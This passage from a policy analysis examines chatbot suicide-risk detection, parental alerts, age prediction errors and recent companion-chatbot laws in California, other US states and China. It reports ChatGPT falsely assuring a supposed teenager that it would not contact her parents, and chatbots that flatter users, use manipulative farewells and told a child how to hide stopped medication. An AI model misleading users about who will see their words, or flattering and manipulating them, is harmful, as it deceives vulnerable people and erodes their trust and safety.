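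Every character in the alert test was in crisis, so the test measured missed crises but not false alarms. OpenAI could pass it by alerting parents at the first mention of sadness, but many parents would soon ignore the alerts. The institute notes that some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. People use those apps because they are struggling, so their users are probably much more likely to be in crisis, and a larger share of the alerts will be correct.

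One character was a fourteen-year-old girl who lived with an abusive father. In their messages, testers warned that he would kill her if the chatbot contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but an alert could have put a real girl in her position in more danger. She needed help from someone else, which a system that can only notify the linked parent cannot provide.

Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News. That gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's failures.

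### What human review adds and what it costs

The staff who check a conversation before OpenAI sends an alert can recognise a song lyric or a school essay that the software flagged by mistake. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags in the 99% specificity example and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, the remaining flags would cover 1,215 users at risk and about 999 others. The share of correct flags would rise from 12% to 55%. But the reviewers would also reject correct flags for 135 people at risk, raising the number missed from 150 to 285 out of 1,500.

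To achieve this, they would have to read the private conversations of more than 11,000 people, about 88% of whom were not at risk. OpenAI limits what it tells a parent or contact, but the reviewer still sees the user's private conversation. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told a supposed sixteen-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were switched on. A teenager who relied on such a promise would unknowingly be confiding in strangers and possibly her parents.

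Review also takes a lot of labour. If an operator scanned a billion users a week at 99% specificity, its software would flag about 11.3 million of them. Spending five minutes on each flagged user's conversations would take roughly 24,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, which is feasible partly because it offers these alerts only for linked teenagers and for adults who have nominated someone. A company that wanted people to review every flagged user would need a much larger staff or a much higher threshold, and a higher threshold would miss more people.

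Even OpenAI's one-hour target could be too slow for a brief crisis, and an alert can be hard to act on when it arrives. The alerts the institute received did not give the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether the danger had arisen minutes or hours earlier.

Reviewers will also sometimes disagree with one another. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They were rating the replies, not how much danger the user was in, but judging danger from a transcript is unlikely to be easier.

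### Errors in estimating age

Several imposed interventions apply only to minors, so an operator can also go wrong by misjudging a user's age. OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026. The system's estimate is based on signals such as when someone uses ChatGPT, what they talk about, and the age they gave.

The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would leave about 12 million without the full protections. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were wrongly placed in the teenage version and felt that correcting the mistake would invade their privacy. Adults can leave that version by verifying their age, but someone who has been writing about suicide may not want to attach proof of identity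 to the account.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested several ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 messages on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version. According to Fried, OpenAI says predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks, so the test may have ended too soon to show a permanent failure. A 13-year-old in crisis during those two weeks would have only some of the extra protections.

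Age is still easier to estimate reliably than suicidal danger, because minors are common. If one user in ten is under 18, and the system misses 12% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults (a hypothetical figure), about two-thirds of the accounts in the teenage version will belong to teenagers. That may be accurate enough for content filters, which an adult can have removed.

Error-prone detection is much less adequate for calling the authorities, as OpenAI planned to do for some teenagers in imminent danger. The system has to be right about both the user's age and the danger. If two-thirds of age flags and 57% of crisis flags are right, and the errors are independent, both flags will be right only about 38% of the time. If the system mistook Ruth for a teenager because she had spent the evening on her niece's homework, she could face a police visit that the company's policy for adults would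 have spared her.

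## What recent laws require, and what supports each rule

If Ruth is an adult and writes about suicide, California requires the chatbot company to refer her to a crisis line, and she decides whether to contact it. If she is a child, or if the company does not establish her age, a law whose main duties begin in July 2027 will require the company to end her session after an hour. No chatbot law that California has enacted would send a police officer to her home.

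Twelve American states now regulate companion chatbots. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), all twelve require companies to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The table compares the rules most relevant to Ruth, along with a California bill that stalled and China's national rules.

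| Rule | Who it protects | Trigger | What the user can refuse | Who can lift it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243: crisis referral | All users | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The help | Nothing to lift | Since January 2026 |
| California SB 243: break reminder | Users the company knows are minors | Every three hours of continuous use | The break | Not specified | Until the end of 2026 |
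| California SB 1119: time limits | Under-18s, and adults if the company does not establish ages | One hour in a session or two in a day | Nothing | A linked parent; for an adult, the company once it knows she is one | From July 2027 |
| California SB 1119: immediate danger | The same users | Credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | A helpline, but not a message to a parent | The company chooses which to provide | From July 2027 |
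| California AB 1988: pause | All users | Second sign of intended harm within 72 hours | The crisis line, but not the pause | A human moderator | Stalled in the Senate |
| New York: referral and AI reminder | All users | Suicidal thoughts; every three hours | Any suggestion to act | Nothing to lift | Already in force |
| Oregon: additional intervention | All users | Continued suicidal thoughts after a referral | Depends on the company's protocol | Depends on the protocol | From 2027 |
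| China: contacting someone | Users of emotional companion services | A threat to life or of major property loss | Nothing | Nobody can recall the message | Since July 2026 |
| China: usage reminder | Probably only users who show signs of dependence | Every two hours of continuous use | The break | Nothing to lift | Since July 2026 |

### Referrals and reminders

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, California's existing law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. The statute's crisis referral requirement, reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers users of every age. The law also bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm.

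California requires a company to send the break reminder only to users it knows are minors. The company doesn't have to send one to adults, however long they chat.

Several states require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI. This is different from suggesting that users stop, though the two may be confused. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), New York, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require the reminder every three hours for all users. Connecticut and Washington require it every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

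Referrals and reminders both offer help and leave the choice to the user. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) presented SB 243 as a response to emotional manipulation by companion chatbots, particularly the way they answered users who mentioned suicide. This is a good reason to change the chatbot's answers but a weaker reason to expect a hotline link to help, since Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable association between referrals and whether people contacted a professional.

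From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issue each year, but not how many people call after seeing one. Legislators will therefore not soon know whether the referrals work. A company could also raise its total by showing referrals to users who don't need them.

California's legislators had some reason to doubt the value of reminding users that a chatbot is not human. *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of SB 1119 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, who found that chatbots' design makes them seem misleadingly human despite such reminders. SB 1119 still requires companies to give children these reminders and repeat them during long conversations.

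### California's six-month gap

SB 1119 replaces SB 243's rules for children in stages. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 in a package on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The final text (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*) deletes the three-hour reminder without setting a later date, so the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule. The new duties towards children begin on 1 July.

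During those six months, neither SB 243's break reminder nor its replacement will be in effect. The same deletion removes SB 243's requirement that companies take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for known minors. SB 1119 leaves SB 243's crisis referral in place.

The gap may be an accident. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, had complained that the two laws would impose different notice rules for the same child, and deleting the older rules solved that problem. SB 300, another bill that would have amended the same section, did not pass either. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) records that it went to the inactive file on 30 August. Companies can keep sending the reminder voluntarily, which would cost them almost nothing.

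### California's time limits for children

SB 1119's chapter on children is called "Adam's Law". Adam Raine's parents were campaigning for chatbot rules in California in the weeks before Newsom signed the bill, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. By default, a company must limit users under 18 to one hour per session and two hours a day across all its companion chatbots. It must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some allowance for stored chats from age 16.

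Only a parent who has linked an account can change these settings. The limit is therefore a nudge for the parent but is imposed on the child. Letting parents change it partly answers Ambrose's objection that families differ too much for one rule. But teenagers whose parents never link an account will get the state's limit, whatever their families prefer.

If Ruth were fifteen and began typing at 11 p.m., her session would end at midnight. The law does not define how long she must wait before starting a new one. If the company counts each day from midnight, she would also get a new two-hour allowance then, so with a short break every hour she could still be typing at 2 a.m. A parent who wants her asleep would do better to set quiet hours.

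SB 1119's time limit has no exception for conversations about suicide. If a user first mentions suicide after 58 minutes, she must receive a referral, but the chatbot may stop replying two minutes later. A company could reduce that risk by bringing in a counsellor before the session ends, though the law does not require it.

These limits can also apply to adults. A company may either establish its users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. If it does the latter, it may not relax the time limits for any user until it actually knows that she is not a child. Ruth, who is thirty-four, could therefore have a conversation cut off after an hour, whatever her state of mind, because the company had decided not to check ages.

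Companies that do establish ages will rely mainly on a signal from the user's device. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, from 2027 parents will be able to set up a child's phone or computer to report an age bracket without identifying the child. The signal will probably misclassify fewer adults than guesses based on their conversations. But a child who borrows a parent's laptop could still appear to be an adult.

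### What supports the one-hour limit

Most of the evidence in the committee's analysis is about the harm chatbots may do, and very little is about time spent using them. The committee cited lawsuits over the deaths of young users and a letter in which 42 attorneys general described chatbots that pursued romantic relationships with children, encouraged eating disorders and told a child how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking medication. According to Ellison's report, about half of teenagers used companion chatbots and 11% used them daily. Ellison also called the products potentially "extremely addictive" and listed overuse among their main risks.

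That report is the closest the committee came to justifying a time limit. The analysis cites no trial of a time limit on any product and gives no reason for choosing one hour over thirty minutes or three hours. Compulsory limits on children's gaming had shown little benefit in South Korea or China. Most of the harms described in the letter from the attorneys general could happen in the first ten minutes of a conversation.

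Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, made a broader argument in a statement from his office. He pointed to the consequences of failing to address social media and said the stakes were too high to repeat that mistake. His argument supports acting before the evidence is complete. It is more persuasive for children than for adults because a parent can correct a limit that turns out to be wrong for a particular child.

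TechNet objected that legislators had set the same limits for very different products. California's definition of a companion chatbot can include a general-purpose assistant, so a seventeen-year-old writing an essay could reach the same limit as one talking to a simulated boyfriend. The essay example is fair, even though the limits would burden TechNet's members. A parent can lift the limit, but only by linking an account. TechNet also argued that fixed limits pre-empt the risk assessments the bill requires, which are supposed to show what each product needs.

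The limits were also a compromise with people who wanted stricter rules. In 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. He thought it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Connecticut has since adopted a similar approach, according to Tobey and colleagues. A company that can't rule out the behaviour listed in Connecticut's law may therefore have to keep minors off its product.

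SB 1119 may eventually produce some of the missing evidence. Outside auditors must describe the tests a company has done to see whether its protections work. The first audits are due by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a summary of the confidential reports.

### When a child is in immediate danger

If a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child, SB 1119 requires it to do at least one of two things. It can impose an intervention by notifying, as soon as practicable, a parent whose account is linked to the child's, and telling the child that it is doing so. Or it can offer help by giving the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline.

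A company can therefore comply without telling anyone. It could show fifteen-year-old Ruth a button that connects her to 988, and she could ignore it. The version of the bill that the Assembly committee analysed in July required a company to notify a linked parent within 12 hours, by default, if the child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. The final law requires a more serious threat and lets the company choose whether to notify a parent, which should mean fewer false alarms but also fewer alerts to parents of children who need help.

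The company must not notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, and must provide the helpline connection instead. This exception would protect a girl like the fourteen-year-old with a violent father in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, but only if she had told the chatbot about him or the company had learned of the danger some other way.

If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it has a separate duty to notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so, and to keep the relevant records for at least three years. This provision does not repeat the exception for a dangerous parent. A company that learns a girl has survived a suicide attempt might therefore have to rely on the words "if practicable" to avoid alerting a father who had abused her.

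The committee's analysis listed parental alerts among the steps OpenAI announced after Adam Raine's parents sued, but included no evidence of how well alerts work. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, none of the newly linked parents received an alert, but the results came out in October, after Newsom had signed the bill. Under the new law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each child affected by an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue.

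In their lawsuit, Raine's parents asked for conversations to end automatically. SB 1119 does not require this, but a different bill would have come much closer.

### From a 20-minute pause to an open-ended lockout

Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988 in February 2026. The bill's first version would have required a chatbot that detected a sign of intended harm to acknowledge the user's distress, show the 988 number and warn that a pause might follow. If the user repeated or escalated the statement, the chatbot would have to stop replying for 20 minutes, after which the pause would end automatically.

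In April, Pellerin rewrote the bill while it was before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The second sign would now have to come within 72 hours of the first, and only a human moderator could end the pause that followed. The moderator would have to record the reasons for what they decided, including any decision to notify other people, which the company's published policy would have to allow. The company could not describe the pause to the user as a punishment.

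The second version was better by Feinberg's standard, because someone would at least have read what Ruth wrote. But it set no limit on how long she might wait. If the company had too few moderators at two in the morning, she could have been without the chatbot until the next day.

Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, argued that people in acute distress were turning to products that could not care for them properly. In its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it cited Raine's case, a Stanford study of inappropriate answers to people with serious mental health conditions, and Brown University research on chatbots that failed to meet clinical standards. It added that timely human intervention can greatly reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes.

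This is good evidence that a chatbot may be the wrong source of help, but not that silence is better. The research on human intervention supports putting Ruth in touch with a counsellor, whereas AB 1988 required only that a moderator read her messages, so she would still have had to contact 988 herself.

The bill's findings said that research on crisis counselling had shown the value of "time-based pauses", but named no study. That claim fitted the original 20-minute pause better than a lockout with no set end. The gambling trials of forced breaks did not test anything comparable.

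The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and counsellors, noticed some of these problems in *Companion Chatbots* (2026). Its staff recommended supporting the bill, and one of its committees agreed, but the committee also asked what evidence supported the 72-hour window and what training moderators would have. Staff also suggested a deadline for the review. The April text left all three matters open, and without a training requirement, an untrained employee might have had to decide whether to call the authorities.

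### Who opposed the pause, and what became of it

Opposition was light at first. The California Legislature's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) records no votes against the bill in any of the three Assembly committees that considered it. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed the bill unless legislators narrowed its definition of a companion chatbot. The Assembly Committee on Health's *Companion chatbots* (2026) advised Pellerin to keep refining the definition of a crisis statement so that low-risk remarks would not trigger pauses.

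On 22 June, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, criticized the bill more strongly. CCIA (2026) argued that human review and reporting would threaten the privacy of people discussing sensitive subjects, and that the bill would apply to speech from people who were not in crisis. It also argued that fixed procedures would stop companies from adopting better clinical practices as they developed. It wanted legislators to specify safety outcomes and let companies choose the methods.

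The complaint about harmless speech is convincing, because most of the alarms from even a fairly accurate detector can be false. The argument for flexible methods is harder to accept without a way to measure outcomes, because a company could call almost any procedure effective if nobody tracks what happens to users after a conversation.

AB 1988 passed the Assembly in May but never received a hearing in its first Senate committee. The bill's official history shows that the committee scheduled a hearing three times in June and cancelled each one at Pellerin's request. One was due on the day CCIA published its objections. The last cancellation, on 26 June, is the last recorded action. The two-year session ended on 31 August with no record of a Senate vote, so the bill has almost certainly lapsed, and a compulsory pause in California would need a new bill.

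### What follows a referral in Oregon and Colorado

Oregon's law is less specific. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the company must provide "additional intervention" and use clinical best practices and expertise to decide what form it takes. This could mean asking what is stopping the user from calling, bringing a counsellor into the conversation, or locking the user out. The law leaves companies and their clinical advisers to choose between offering more help and imposing it.

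This avoids writing an untested procedure into law, but it depends on clinical knowledge that barely exists for chatbots. The duty may still change products that stop mentioning outside help after a user refuses it once, as some did in the test by Nepal and colleagues. A company that did nothing further for a user who was still talking about suicide would struggle to show that it had complied.

Colorado and Georgia also require companies to have escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Colorado's law takes effect in 2027. The state's attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues expect them to influence how the state enforces the law. The most important detail for Ruth would be whether escalation requires her consent. A company could reasonably ask the attorney general to settle that before it designs a system that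 contacts someone on her behalf.

New York's law is closer to a pure offer. It requires a referral and regular notices that the user is talking to an AI, and has no extra protections for minors. By July 2026 the state's legislature had passed another bill modelled partly on AB 1064, which some children's advocates preferred to California's approach.

### China's duty to contact someone

China has gone furthest towards imposing escalation on adults. In December 2025, its internet regulator published a draft that would have required companies to have a person take over the conversation and to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes a duty to intervene and promptly contact the guardian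 or emergency contact, but does not describe a requirement for a person to take over.

The final version is easier for companies to follow, since they don't need enough trained staff to join every such conversation. It may be worse for users, because a person who took over could have asked Ruth what she meant before anyone alerted her family. According to the law firm's summary, the final measures let a company intervene in some other way but still require it to alert her family.

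The duty also applies to threats of major property loss, not just suicide. If a user shows extreme emotion but there is no threat to life, the company must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help, which the user can decline.

In China, users must supply an emergency contact when they register. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is similar but optional, so an adult who nominates her sister there has chosen to do so. Naming someone because the service requires it is much weaker evidence that a user wants the company to contact that person. The law firm's summary also mentions no exception for a contact who might harm the user.

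It is not certain who must receive the two-hour usage reminder. The 2025 draft required it for anyone who used a service continuously for more than two hours. In the law firm's English summary of the final text, it applies to users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. Regulators probably narrowed the rule, but the summary might have merged two separate duties, and only the official Chinese text could settle this. Reminding only dependent users would interrupt fewer people, but the company would first have to identify those users.

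Latham & Watkins attributes the measures to the authorities' concern about emotional dependence, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. It mentions no studies of whether alerts or reminders help. Fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that endanger life and have harmful consequences. Authorities can also order a company to stop providing a service, which would matter more to a large company than the fine would.

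### Rules about how the chatbot behaves

California and China also regulate the chatbot itself. California's SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks, encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or praising them out of proportion to the context. China requires companies to let users leave easily and bars them from using further conversation to obstruct users who try. That would rule out many of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. China also requires companies to warn users, where they can, before closing a service. A similar rule for sudden changes of personality might have spared Replika's users some of their shock.

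The evidence California's legislators cited supports rules against flattery better than it supports time limits. The Assembly committee described a study in *Science* in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour by users 49% more often than people did. Even a single flattering exchange made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel. A rule against flattery addresses that problem directly, whereas a chatbot could still flatter a user many times within a one-hour limit.

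Industry groups said an earlier ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too vague to follow, and legislators replaced it with the rule about disproportionate praise. The new rule is clearer, but companies will still have to judge how much praise is proportionate when, for example, a child shares a poem. The design rules protect adults only if a company chooses to treat all its users as children, so California has not adopted Oduro's view that safer design should cover every age.

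These laws could face constitutional challenges. The committee's staff argued that the First Amendment does not protect the speech of an AI operating by itself, and noted that a Florida judge had rejected free speech as a reason to dismiss a lawsuit against Character.AI. The case settled before a higher court could rule. Even if the staff are right about the chatbot's speech, a time limit also restricts what a person can write and read, and a court might treat that differently.

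### Which chatbots the laws cover

Ruth uses a general-purpose chatbot, so these protections apply to her only if the definition of a companion chatbot includes it. California's definition is probably broad enough. The California Broadband & Video Association wanted to borrow New York's narrower one, which covers software that remembers earlier conversations, asks emotional questions unprompted and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that only answered Ruth's messages might not qualify, even if she had confided in it every night since spring.

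China's measures exclude question-and-answer services and work assistants, which raises the same difficulty, because a rule based on a product's purpose will miss people who use the product for something else. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products. They have a reasonable argument that a coding tool should not be subject to rules written for a simulated partner. But exempting a company's most popular chatbot could also remove the law's protection from many people in crisis.

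A federal law could settle the definition for the whole country. The GUARD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require companies to verify users' ages and would bar them from offering AI companions to minors. It is far more restrictive than SB 1119 because parents could not lift the ban. Supporters justified it with accounts from bereaved parents. These are strong evidence of grave harm in particular cases, but they cannot show how many children would be better or worse off without a companion. In June 2026, MultiState described comprehensive federal AI legislation as stalled. If the GUARD Act has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
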